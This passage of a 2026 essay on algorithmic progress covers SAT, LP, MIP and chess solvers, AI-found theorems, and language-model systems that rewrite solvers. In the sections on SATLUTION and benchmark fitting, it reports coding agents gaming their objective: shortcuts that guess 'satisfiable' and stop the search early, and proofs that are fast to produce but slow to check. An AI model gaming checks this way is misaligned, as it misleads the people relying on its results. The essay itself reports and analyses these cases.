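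Grace's evidence varies a lot in quality. Programs for the board game Go gained about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is one free move for the weaker player), and about half of that was probably due to hardware. The largest number that anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power rose ten-thousand-fold in that time, and she could not separate the effects of hardware and algorithms. Gains in the physics simulations came about equally from hardware and software, but researchers had picked those examples afterwards to show off software. She trusts competitions and problems chosen in advance more than examples picked afterwards.

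In most of these domains, progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years, but Sherry and Thompson found large, rare steps. Both can be right, because a worst-case bound changes only when someone proves a theorem. With 163 improvements spread over 113 families and some 80 years, most families go decades without an improvement. Running times on real instances reflect many small gains, and averaging over instances smooths them further. A trick that makes one instance in twenty ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest raises the geometric mean speed by only 12%.

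Worst-case bounds also miss most of what solver developers do. The clause learning, restarts and branching rules that transformed SAT solving left its worst case exponential, and Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential time to another as no improvement, reasoning that large problems stay out of reach. Their definition also excludes parallel programs and running the same work on a graphics processor, so the recent changes in LP would not count either.

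This mismatch has existed since the measure was introduced. According to *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026), the mathematician Jack Edmonds proposed in 1965 to call an algorithm good if a bound on its running time holds at every input size. He immediately warned that a rigid rule of this kind would be unfair to some of the best methods known, such as the simplex method.

### Memory

In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) repeated the survey for the working memory that algorithms need beyond their input and output. They covered 118 families and more than 800 algorithms, and worked out most of the memory figures themselves because only 14% of the papers gave any.

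Memory use improved even less than running time. Nearly 80% of the families have never improved on the memory use of their first algorithm. One reason is that there was little room to improve. For 84% of the problems, some algorithm needs working memory at most proportional to the input size, while only 39% have an algorithm whose running time is at most proportional to it. The improvements that did occur were large. They outpaced the speed of main memory, which has risen by about 3% a year since 2000, and most also outpaced its capacity, which has grown by 24% a year.

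A faster algorithm can also need more memory. Shamos's method was faster than Grenander's but needed slightly more memory, and programmers had to choose between them until Kadane's beat both. Programmers still face such a choice for 17% of the problems, and that share has risen by about 1.8 percentage points a decade. A survey that measures only running time counts these cases simply as progress.

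### Autumn 2026

The survey of running times shows an average of about two improvements a year across all its families, whereas AI systems produced several in one night. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve 372 major open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) judge this to be more progress in theoretical computer science in 24 hours than in the previous three decades combined. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists faster methods for multiplying matrices, multiplying whole numbers, computing Fourier transforms and solving Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target.

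These improvements are small at any size people use. The best known running time for multiplying two N-by-N matrices fell from about N^2.37 to N^2.25. Ignoring constant factors, that saves a factor of about 2.3 for 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, and practical libraries have never used this line of algorithms. The running time for Subset Sum fell from 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.49n), which halves the work for a list of 100 numbers but counts as zero under the survey's rule.

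### A faster worst case for 3-SAT

Three weeks later OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi had conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no clause has more than three parts, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. A 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer needs about 1.618^n (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). For 100 variables this is about 10^21 steps instead of 10^30, but each extra variable still multiplies the time by 1.618.

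The new algorithm's running time grows as

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the cost of each extra variable sinks towards a factor of 1. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. Both proofs passed the proof checker Lean.

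The result matters most for theorems that assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to show that many problems are hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of finding a group of k people in a network who all know each other, where the assumption implied that the obvious method was essentially the best possible. Such results may still be true, but they have lost their support. The algorithm does not help with Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

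No SAT solver has gained anything from this algorithm, and none will. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, by Stefan Szeider, one of the researchers behind the Time Leap Challenge, uses OpenAI's own parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every assignment. For the faster of its two versions, the threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The number of atoms in the universe, about 10^80, has 81 digits. Below the threshold, the method is exhaustive search, which is far worse than a solver from 1992.

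Even with C set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula exceeds 1.618^n at a thousand, a million and a billion variables, and drops below it only at around 10^25. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a post on practical uses of the result, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) expect that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the clause-learning method that SAT solvers use.

### Linear programming

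On 24 November OpenAI settled two old questions about linear programming, both relevant to the methods inside LP solvers. One is how the work depends on the numbers in the problem. LP has been known to take polynomial time since Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979, but the bound grows with the number of digits in the data. If the workshop had 24.0000001 hours instead of 24, the bound would allow more arithmetic operations, although the problem would still have two products and two limits. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls this question one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the bound on its arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and limits.

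The other result is about the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle it. OpenAI's counterexample shows that in some problems every path between certain corners is too long, so no simplex method that only visits exact corners can run in polynomial time in the worst case.

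Huiberts expects the counterexample to have little practical effect. The smallest one has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex codes don't stick to exact corners. They shift the limits slightly as they go, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

The strongly polynomial algorithm is harder to dismiss. It came too late to explain the LP gains in Gurobi 14.0, which appeared the same month, and no solver could have adopted it in the days since. Some theoretical advances in LP have led to practical solvers and others have not. Karmarkar's method led to the barrier codes, but the ellipsoid method, which answered a famous question, never became a serious rival to simplex in practice.

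### Looking for a cluster after a tool

At least six textbook problems got better worst-case bounds within two months in autumn 2026, just after a new kind of system appeared. By the survey's count of improvements, this is clearly a cluster, since that many would take about three years at the long-run average rate. OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems the company gave it, so the cluster also reflects how many problems it could try. Whether such a system is a tool is debatable, since in the 3-SAT case it also did the researcher's work. These improvements have not shortened the solvers' running times.

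The 1970s are the only period in the survey when a new tool might have sped up progress. Improvements peaked soon after Edmonds proposed his standard in 1965, and a shared way of comparing algorithms is a tool in much the same sense as a benchmark. But university computing also grew quickly in those years, and the survey has little earlier data for comparison because few authors had a reason to publish growth rates before the standard existed. Stearns and colleagues introduced a measure of memory use in 1965 too, but no burst of improvements followed, and even in the 2010s fewer than a third of new algorithms had a known memory bound. A shared measure evidently isn't enough without interest in the problem or room to improve.

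Compilers, libraries and benchmark sets could affect this survey's results only by helping someone prove a theorem, because they don't change how an algorithm's step count grows. Grace's running times could reflect these tools' direct effect, and her smooth curves are mild evidence against large, sudden improvements. But she measured each field's progress and had little data on the inputs behind it, so she could not attribute a change in the rate of progress to a tool or to growth in the number of researchers.

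Small effects would not show up in either study. The survey of running times records about 20 improvements a decade, and that number would typically vary by four or five through chance alone. A tool that made theorists a quarter more productive for ten years would add only about five improvements.

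## Automated tuning and solver code written by AI

Some tools automate part of deciding what to change in a program, a choice that compilers and benchmark sets leave to the researcher. Since the late 2000s, software has searched for better solver settings, and since about 2024, language models have written new solver code.

### Searching for settings

A modern SAT solver can have hundreds of settings, such as how often to restart or whether to simplify the formula first. Developers choose default values that do reasonably well on a mix of problems, so other values are often better for a particular type of problem.

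In 2009, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Thomas Stützle published ParamILS, a program that searches for such values. It starts from the defaults, changes one setting at a time, reruns the solver on some training instances and keeps the changes that make it faster. When no single change helps, it alters several settings at random and resumes the search from there. In 2011, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown published SMAC, which is designed to waste fewer runs. It fits a statistical model that predicts running time from the settings, uses the model to choose which settings to try next, and updates it after every trial.

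*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a recent version of SMAC had 50 trials to tune Kissat on 80 generated instances called Zamkeller. Kissat's PAR-2 score fell from 2,219 to 488. The researchers then changed the settings one by one. Switching off simplification alone cut the score to 496, and switching off variable elimination alone cut it to 561. Most other changes left it between 1,700 and 2,200, and one raised it to 4,139. Variable elimination is one of the most useful ideas in SAT solving since 2005, but it made Kissat slower on these instances.

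Tuning improved Kissat's score by a geometric mean factor of 1.6 over eleven sets of instances, but by less than 10% on four of those sets. For CaDiCaL, the factor was 1.3.

SATzilla (2008) chooses a whole solver instead of settings. It measures features of a formula, such as the numbers of variables and clauses, predicts how long each solver in its collection would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. It won several medals in the 2007 SAT competition. Selection can at most match the virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver that always picks the fastest one in the collection for each formula. Green, Le Goues and Brown note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) that the virtual best solver would have beaten the winner of every SAT competition so far.

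Yearly progress did not speed up after these tools spread. On all four benchmark sets in the SAT Museum's data, the yearly gain fell after 2008 and recovered only a little after 2016. In MIP, CPLEX gained about 17% a year in the decade to 2012, and Gurobi has slowed since 2015. Automatic tuning does work on MIP solvers too, as CPLEX solved 232 instances with the MindOpt Adapter.

But these records would leave out most of the gains from tuning, because they measure one version of each solver on a mixture of problems. If a chip company tunes Kissat to its own circuits, it gets a faster solver, but the museum's curves stay the same.

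### Rewriting chosen parts of a solver

Tuning can only choose among options that a developer has already built, whereas language models can write new ones. In *AutoSAT* (2026), a project that goes back to 2024, Sun, Ye and colleagues first asked models for a complete solver based on clause learning, but the code was too simple to compete. They then gave the models the source code of EasySAT, a basic solver of a few hundred lines, and asked them to rewrite individual heuristics, the rules of thumb for decisions such as when to restart.

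The search was simple. In one version, the system kept one current solver, made one altered copy, tested both on the target instances and kept the better one. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat, including tuned versions of it, on 12 of 19 sets of instances, and beat Kissat on four.

The same group's next system, AutoModSAT, starts from a stronger solver, ModSAT, which is MiniSat with one more heuristic and code reorganised so that a language model can change seven of its functions. An expert had to do this preparation by hand. For each set of instances, the system first uses half of them to test which functions are worth changing. It is then allowed 50 requests to DeepSeek-V3, a cheap Chinese model. Separate prompts tell the model to write a new function, reject code that does the same as the old version, and repair code that fails to run. The experiments covered 435 instances in eleven sets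 and ran on five 128-core servers.

One function it wrote sets how far the solver goes back at a restart. The function keeps a short-term and a long-term average of the quality of the clauses the solver learns. If recent clauses are more than 20% worse than the long-term average, the solver drops all its choices. If they are slightly worse, it drops half of them, and otherwise it drops just the latest.

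The table gives PAR-2 scores for five of the eleven sets (lower is better). The last row gives the geometric mean improvement over Kissat's default score across all eleven sets.

| Set | Kissat | Kissat, tuned | ModSAT | ModSAT, tuned | AutoModSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register allocation (20) | 8,501 | 6,303 | 7,149 | 6,879 | 1,178 |
| Hamiltonian (40) | 457 | 295 | 581 | 228 | 133 |
| Minesweeper (88) | 145 | 48 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
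| Zamkeller (80) | 2,219 | 488 | 3,473 | 2,861 | 2,053 |
| Knight's tour (56) | 8,794 | 8,521 | 8,766 | 8,175 | 7,830 |
| All eleven, improvement on Kissat | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

AutoModSAT's best result was on register allocation, where it solved 18 of the 20 instances and Kissat solved four. On the Zamkeller instances, tuned Kissat was far ahead of AutoModSAT. The seven functions don't control simplification. Switching simplification off by hand helped AutoModSAT but did not close the gap, because ModSAT is a weak starting point for these instances.

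Some of the lead over Kissat comes from the base solver. On the Minesweeper instances, which every solver finishes, even plain MiniSat scored 9.9 against Kissat's 145 (lower is better), probably because Kissat spends more time on preparation than these easy instances need. The comparison with ModSAT is the fairest measure of the model's contribution. The model's rewriting improved ModSAT's score by a factor of 2.2, while tuning with the same budget of 50 trials improved it by a factor of 1.3.

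### Agents that change a whole code base

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built mainly at NVIDIA that lets language models change any part of a solver. One Claude model plans the changes and another writes the code. SATLUTION started from the source code of five entrants to the 2024 SAT competition, including that year's winner, Kissat.

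In each cycle, the planning model proposes changes based on earlier results, and the coding model makes them. The system compiles the solver, runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes, then runs it on harder instances with known answers and checks every assignment and proof. If the solver passes, the system runs it on all 400 instances of the 2024 competition and uses the results to plan the next cycle. Running all 400 could take up to 23 days on one processor, but a cluster of 800 machines finished in about an hour.

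After 70 cycles, the code had grown by more than 10,000 lines. During those cycles, 11 versions crashed on some instances, four failed the correctness checks and nine were much slower.

Yu and colleagues chose the five solvers and wrote the evaluation programs, part of the feedback and an initial set of rules. The rules included basic knowledge of SAT solving and a ban on tricks for particular instances. In an early trial without these rules, 20 cycles produced seven failures and eight solvers that were much slower. The models' ideas included shortcuts that stopped the search early and guessed that a formula was satisfiable.

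SATLUTION did not enter the 2025 competition. Yu and colleagues ran its solvers, the competition's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, and the runner-up, Kissat, on the 2025 instances using their own machines. SATLUTION's three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 instances, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB and 331 for Kissat. AE-Kissat-MAB and Kissat had solved 327 and 321 in the official competition, so the hardware affects the totals, but their order was the same.

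The system had received feedback only on the 2024 instances, so the 2025 set was new to it. However, only 184 of the 400 instances in that set were new submissions, according to Codel and colleagues. Another 116 were older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 came from the anniversary track, which developers had known for years. If the researchers picked the three solvers by their 2025 scores, the results also slightly overstate the system's performance, because the best score among many versions is partly due to luck.

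Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, which is only partly right. Green and colleagues report that one of them, AE-Kissat-MAB, was produced by language models improving an existing solver. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues describe their method as combining DeepSeek-R1, which analyses strategies, with a Claude model. The comparison with a human-designed solver is therefore the one against Kissat, 347 to 331.

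### A new solver for each kind of problem

Green and colleagues had a model write solvers from scratch, an approach that had failed in the AutoSAT project. Each solver only has to handle one family of formulas. They took 189 families from a public database of 31,809 competition formulas, gave the coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, 80% of each family, and kept the other 20% hidden for the final test. The agent had two hours of working time and ten test runs on outside servers.

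The agent does not have to use the usual SAT methods. For example, one family of problems encodes whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver processes thousands of clauses and searches for an assignment that satisfies them. The specialised solver detects the chessboard structure, counts the rooks and rows, and writes a proof that there are too many rooks.

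Green and colleagues compared each specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on the family's training instances. With a limit of 600 seconds, the specialist was faster on 121 of the 189 families. Its PAR-2 score was 12 times better on average (geometric mean), or five times better with proof-checking time included. On one family, including that time turned a 917-fold advantage into a disadvantage, because the agent had found a quick way to produce a proof that takes very long to check.

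A specialist cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to build. The agent accounted for 91% of the cost but only 27% of the time. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for test runs to finish, so an agent that wrote code instantly would have cut the build time by only about a quarter.

The specialist solvers contain few new ideas. Green and colleagues classified the strategies in nearly 500,000 lines of generated code and concluded that the agents had combined published algorithms with careful programming. The developers of CPLEX 6.5 did something similar when they worked through thirty years of published theory in one release. Some techniques help only a small set of formulas, so they were never worth maintaining in a general solver. If an agent can add one for a few dollars, many of them become usable at once.

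For everyday users, the gain depends on how many similar problems they have. In simulations that counted the time to build a specialist, building one saved time overall for most problem families only above about 2,000 instances. Green and colleagues also put specialists into five real systems, including tools that check chips and programs. In two of them, the specialists beat the built-in solver on new targets. Some of the others run their solver without writing proofs, or reuse its work between similar formulas, which the specialists can't do yet.

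### The 2026 sub-tracks

In 2026 the SAT Competition opened sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers within its main, experimental, parallel and cloud tracks. According to the competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers have the same limits as other solvers, which in the main track are 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes per instance. They can't win the regular prizes, but each track has awards for the best AI-generated and the best AI-tuned solver.

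Satsuma combined with Kissat won the main track, which under these rules means that its developers had not entered it as AI-generated or AI-tuned. Green and colleagues say that an early version of their method, a general solver built from more than a hundred specialists, won "the SAT track". They also list Satsuma and Kissat as the overall winner, so their own win must have been in a narrower category. The organisers rank solvers separately on satisfiable instances, and "the SAT track" may refer to that ranking, either for the whole main track or within an AI sub-track.

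It is unclear how well the labelled solvers did against the others. SAtRes, the Karlsruhe research group, lists winners for the main, parallel and cloud tracks but not for the sub-tracks, and the competition's proceedings had not appeared when Green and colleagues wrote in September. A ranking of all main-track solvers on the same instances would show how they compare, because the labelled solvers ran under the same limits.

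The new rules also change how to read the list of winners. In 2025, a solver that language models had improved was eligible for the main prize and won it. From 2026 on, such a solver can be far ahead of the field and still not appear among the regular winners. An extended SAT Museum will have to include the sub-track winners to show the kind of break in the trend that people are looking for.

### Other kinds of solvers

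Nobody seems to have published a counterpart to SATLUTION for general MIP and LP solvers. The closest work changes the method for one application. *Theory-Driven Modeling and LLM-Guided Evolution for Power System Scheduling* presents a system in which a language model repeatedly revises scoring functions for planning which power stations run and how much each produces. The paper reports that the system is much faster than Gurobi on realistic cases. Specialized programs often beat general solvers on their own task, so this result is weak evidence of progress in MIP.

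The leading MIP and LP solvers are commercial and their code is secret. If Gurobi's developers use coding agents, the effect would show only in release figures, such as the 26% gain in version 14.0, and outsiders could not tell what caused it. MIP results are also harder to check than SAT results. A SAT solver's answer comes with an assignment or a proof that a small program can verify, but a MIP solver's claim that no better solution exists usually comes with nothing comparable. An agent could therefore speed up a MIP solver by introducing an error that is hard to detect.

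LP has no such problem, since prices can prove that a plan is the best one, as in the workshop example. Some open-source LP solvers are also good enough to be worth improving. An AI-written LP solver should be feasible and would be more informative than another SAT result, because LP speedups can be converted directly into years of progress. The theorems AI found in autumn 2026 don't fill this gap, as they concern worst-case bounds and have not made any solver faster.

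In *SolSearch*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used code from a language model to improve the PAR-2 score of Z3, a widely used SMT solver, by 11%. They called the result preliminary. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) covers several such projects and warns that code that compiles can still give wrong answers, so every change needs a correctness check as well as a speed test.

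### Are the gains fitted to the benchmark?

An automated system can run thousands of tests on the same instances, so it has more opportunity than any human developer to fit a solver to them. The score it receives also affects which improvements it makes. In SATLUTION, Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR-2 score for the first 33 cycles to keep the agents from gaming it. While the feedback focused on the number of solved instances, the solvers improved mostly on "no" instances. Once PAR-2 scores were added, the agents focused on solving "yes" instances faster, because that lowers the score more.

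This objection applies most strongly to the AutoModSAT scores, because the system searched for heuristics on the full set of instances and the main results are for those same instances. In further tests, its solvers carried over to new instances of the same kind but had difficulty with other kinds.

Green and colleagues provide a much stronger reply, because they kept a fifth of every family hidden. If the agents had memorised their training instances, the specialists would have done much worse on the hidden ones, but the typical specialist's score was only 1% worse. The competition winners, which nobody had trained on either part, did equally well on both. A few specialists did much worse on the hidden instances, but nearly as many did much better, which looks more like chance variation within a family than like fitting to the training instances. In one clear failure, a specialist could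 not handle a hidden formula whose variables had been renamed, because the family's training instances included no such formula.

These tests show that the gains carry over to unseen instances of a familiar kind, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds. When Green and colleagues ran each of the 189 specialists on the other families, only 27 attempted more than half of them. The others quickly returned "unknown", as the researchers had instructed.

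For general solvers, SATLUTION's result on the 2025 set is the best evidence, since it measures transfer to a later year's competition. But it covers only one year, and a solver's ranking can change with the instances. SBVA-CaDiCaL won by a wide margin in 2023 but was slightly behind the previous winner on other years' instances. Outsiders can't repeat the test on more sets, because SATLUTION is not open source.

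AE-Kissat-MAB's lead looks smaller outside the competition. Green and colleagues compared four recent winners on 189 families of instances. AE-Kissat-MAB was the best of the four on 30.5% of families, while the 2024 version of Kissat, an ordinary hand-written solver, was best on 32.0%. Part of the difference from the competition result may come from the test's time limit, which was 600 seconds instead of 5,000, and from counting each family equally however many instances it had.

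### How many years of progress

In the museum's data, the best solvers gained between 1.4 and 4.6 percentage points a year from 2016 to 2021, depending on the benchmark set. The table uses those rates to convert the leads on the 2025 instances into years of progress. The rivals are solvers from the same competition, so the leads already exclude the year of progress since SATLUTION's starting point.

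| Solver | Compared with | Extra instances solved, of 400 | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | Kissat, official results | 6 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| SATLUTION's best | AE-Kissat-MAB, same machines | 13 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| SATLUTION's best | Kissat, same machines | 16 | 0.9 to 2.9 |

AE-Kissat-MAB does somewhat better on PAR-2, with a score 6.5% lower than Kissat's. PAR-2 scores usually fall 4% a year, so that is equivalent to 1.7 years of progress. None of these leads is extraordinary. By the same calculation, Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking method rather than a coding agent, was equivalent to about three years of progress.

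The gains from specialized solvers look far larger, but they shouldn't be converted into years of progress at 4% a year, because that rate describes a single solver's progress on a mixture of problems. At that rate, a fivefold improvement in PAR-2 would equal 39 years of progress. Tuning Kissat separately for each of the eleven sets gives a 1.6-fold improvement, which would equal almost 12 years, yet users have been able to tune solvers this way for more than a decade without any break in the record. The large gains mostly reflect how much speed a general solver loses by having to handle every kind of problem.

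It is too early to say whether AI-written code has changed the long-run rate of progress. SATLUTION's progress looks like a one-time gain. It improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles, when it combined the strengths of its five starting solvers, and more slowly after that. It needed about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances it was training on. The backlog of published tricks also suggests a one-time gain, because an agent can work through it only once. Green and colleagues' solver might be a bigger gain, since it is a general solver that contains many specialists, but it needs a test on problem families that none of them was built for.

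The rate of progress would change only if the gains continued after the backlog ran out. The SAT record has moved ahead by at most one to three years' worth of progress, measured on one year's instances. The convention is to wait for two surprising results in a row, so the earliest useful evidence would come from the 2027 competition, if someone runs the labelled and unlabelled solvers from both years on the same machines.

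## Counting the breaks and applying the rate to machine learning

Sixteen of the tools in these fields have a rough arrival date and at least three years of measurements afterwards. The table lists them by date, with any break that followed within about three years. The size of a break is the number of years of progress that came at once, except for Fishtest, which changed the rate of progress.

| Tool | Date | Field | Break within about three years | Size | Other explanations |
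|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable LP codes (MINOS, XMP) | 1977–79 | LP | none known | | few timings survive |
| CPLEX's callable library | 1988 or mid-1990s | LP, MIP | fast LP years, or the MIP step of 1998 | about 6 (MIP) | new LP methods; thirty years of unused theory |
| Standard matrix routines (BLAS, LAPACK) | 1990–92 | LP | none of its own | | fast years already under way |
| MIPLIB | 1992 | MIP | step in 1994 | about 4 | dual simplex method |
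| DIMACS file format | 1993 | SAT | none on mixed instances | | clause learning was still slow |
| Tuned matrix libraries (ATLAS, GotoBLAS) | about 2000 | LP | none | | solvers do little dense arithmetic |
| Regular SAT competitions | 2002 | SAT | unclear, differs by benchmark set | | Chaff came just before |
| Mittelmann's public rankings | about 2003 | LP | none | | standstill from 2004 |
| MiniSat's source code | 2003 | SAT | step around 2006 | about 5, over three years | preprocessing, frequent restarts |
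| Fruit's source code | 2005 | chess | step in 2008 | about 4 | Rybka's own ideas |
| CUDA | 2007 | LP | none | | no suitable algorithm until 2021 |
| Stockfish's and Ippolit's source code | about 2008 | chess | none | | |
| Automatic tuning (ParamILS, SMAC) | 2009–11 | SAT, MIP | none | | gains go to users with one kind of problem |
| Fishtest | 2013 | chess | change of slope | 1.8 to 3.6 times the usual rate | earlier lull, catching up, donated computers |
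| Required proofs | 2013 | SAT | no rise | | new techniques targeted "yes" instances |
| AlphaFold 2's code | 2021 | protein structure | step in 2022 | no usual rate to compare | the release contained a better method |

The MiniSat break is the only one whose size needs a new calculation. MiniSat's 2008 version solved 13.8 percentage points more of the 2022 set of SAT instances than its 2005 version. The best solvers gained an average of 2.9 points a year on that set between 1997 and 2021, so MiniSat's three-year gain equals almost five years of progress at the average rate.

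The table omits compilers because they improve by a few percent a year and didn't arrive on a single date. The protein and SMT contests have no comparable scores from before they began, and the survey of textbook algorithms is too coarse to show changes over a three-year window. Coding agents that rewrite SAT solvers only appeared in 2025, so their three-year window isn't over.

### A strict and a loose count

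Fishtest is the only tool that meets a strict rule, under which the break must be visible and the tool must be its main cause. Stockfish's progress sped up within months of Fishtest's arrival, and the tool let developers measure gains that they previously could not. METR reports that Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points from 2013 to 2026, or around 50 a year, in games that a third party runs between every development build and one unchanging opponent on the same machine. That yearly rate is twice the long-run rate for chess software, though part of the gain came from the neural network added in 2020.

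A loose rule counts any break that followed a tool, whatever caused it. Six tools qualify under this rule: the callable library, MIPLIB, MiniSat, Fruit, Fishtest and AlphaFold 2's code.

With so few cases, dividing the number of breaks k by the number of tools n gives a poor estimate of the rate. For example, zero breaks among three tools would give a rate of zero, meaning a break could never happen. A standard correction adds one break and one non-break to the data, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

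estimated rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

strict: (1 + 1) / (16 + 2) = 2/18 = 11%

loose: (6 + 1) / (16 + 2) = 7/18 = 39%

The same starting assumption gives a range. The chance that the true rate is above some value x equals the chance of seeing at most k breaks in n + 1 independent tries if the rate is exactly x. For the strict count and x = 25%, this is

0.75^17 + 17 × 0.25 × 0.75^16 = 0.008 + 0.043 = 5%

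There is a 5% chance that the rate is above 25% and a 5% chance that it is below 2%, so the 90% range is 2% to 25%. For the loose count, the range is 21% to 58%.

If we doubt that Fishtest caused the speedup, there are no breaks in sixteen tries and the estimated rate is 6%. If we count the coding agents of 2025 as a strict break, there are two in seventeen and the estimated rate is 16%.

### How often a break follows by chance

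The loose rate is about what we would expect if the tools had no effect. Bixby's record of MIP solvers runs from 1991 to 2007 and has two large jumps, in 1994 and 1998. A useless tool that arrived at a random time between 1991 and 2004 would have had a 46% chance of being followed by a jump within three years, because arrivals in 1991–94 or 1995–98 qualify, which is six of the thirteen years. In SAT solving, the museum's curators describe a jump every three to five years, so a three-year window would contain one at least 60% of the time.

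The loose count therefore measures how often these fields have breaks, but it is almost no evidence that tools cause them. It will still be useful for judging a bend in the machine learning record, whose cause is also disputed.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

The calculation treats the sixteen tools as independent, but they are not. GotoBLAS, Mittelmann's rankings and CUDA all arrived shortly before or during the same standstill in LP, so whatever caused it accounts for several of the "none" entries. The 1998 jump in MIP could be due to the callable library, the 1996 edition of MIPLIB or the vendors' private collections of models. If the sixteen tools provide only as much information as eight independent ones, the loose count becomes three in eight. The estimate is then 40%, almost unchanged, but the range widens to 17–66%.

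The choice of rows has little effect on the rates. For example, counting the 1996, 2003 and 2010 editions of MIPLIB as separate tools would add one loose break and two non-breaks, lowering the strict rate from 11% to 10% and the loose rate from 39% to 38%.

A worse problem is that all the fields were chosen because they have good records. Fields have good records when a computer can check answers easily and enough people care to keep old programs. A testing system like Fishtest can help a great deal in such a field, but much less in one where people have to judge the results. On the other hand, these fields could already measure progress before most of the tools arrived, so a field with no measurements might gain more from its first benchmark. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and no formula based on these sixteen cases can account for either.

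### AI Impacts' count of abrupt progress

AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends for abrupt change. By April 2020 it had found ten events that each equalled more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure, and 53 smaller events that each equalled at least ten years. The large ones include the atomic bomb, for explosive power per kilogram, and the transatlantic telegraph of 1858, for the time a message took to cross the ocean.

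None of the sixteen tools led to a jump of ten years. AI Impacts found such jumps, partly because it had asked the public for examples of abrupt progress and offered money for them. Its sample therefore contains far more jumps than a random one would. It also counted new products, whereas most of the sixteen tools could improve a product only through researchers' work.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a higher bar in a fast field. MIP solvers got about 48% faster in an ordinary year of the 1990s and early 2000s, so a ten-year jump would have had to make them about 50 times as fast in one release. Machine learning also moves quickly, so a forecaster should expect few ten-year jumps there.

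### Can a tool matter without leaving a break?

Ten of the sixteen tools left no visible break, but they may still have had an effect, because a tool can sustain a trend that would otherwise have slowed. Suppose that ideas get harder to find, so that the same researchers produce 5% less progress each year. Tools that raise their output by 5% a year would cancel this decline, and the record would be a straight line. Without the tools, the rate of progress would halve in about 14 years.

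This argument is hard to test because it fits any record without a break. A fair test would need a similar field that never got the tool. The closest case is LP between 2004 and 2015, when researchers had better libraries, compilers and rankings than ever, but the standard algorithms did not improve. Tools may have helped in those years, but they did not keep the trend going.

Slow adoption can hide an effect as well. If a tool makes solvers 1.3 times as fast, and developers take ten years to adopt it fully, it adds 2.7% a year. Gurobi's yearly gains in MIP are far too uneven to show that. The releases from 2022 to 2025 gained 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 8.2% over all models. (METR gives 0.6% for the last of these, which is what Gurobi reported for LP. With 8.2% instead, METR's total gain over the four releases rises from a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5.)

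A tool may also speed up one stage of the work and leave the others as slow as before. If it makes a share s of the work f times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s / f)

If a tool makes 30% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4. METR cites an example from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaEvolve system made a matrix routine used in training the Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, so the routine must have accounted for about a twentieth of that time.

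METR was puzzled that reported software vulnerabilities rose steeply in 2026 while the trend in records of algorithmic efficiency did not change, even though Yuksekgonul and colleagues had improved in January on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. METR suggests that people may have spent far more money on looking for vulnerabilities, that language models may be better at that task, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. In the last case, algorithmic progress would have sped up without appearing in public records.

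How much a quiet record should lower a forecaster's belief in a tool depends on how likely a break was in either case. Suppose that a useful tool is followed by a visible break 60% of the time, and that a useless one is followed by a break 40% of the time, roughly the loose rate. Someone who starts at even odds and then sees no break should move to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 40%

One record without a break is weak evidence. Four independent ones would lower the figure to about 16%, but the LP cases show that such records are rarely independent.

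### How fast machine learning has improved

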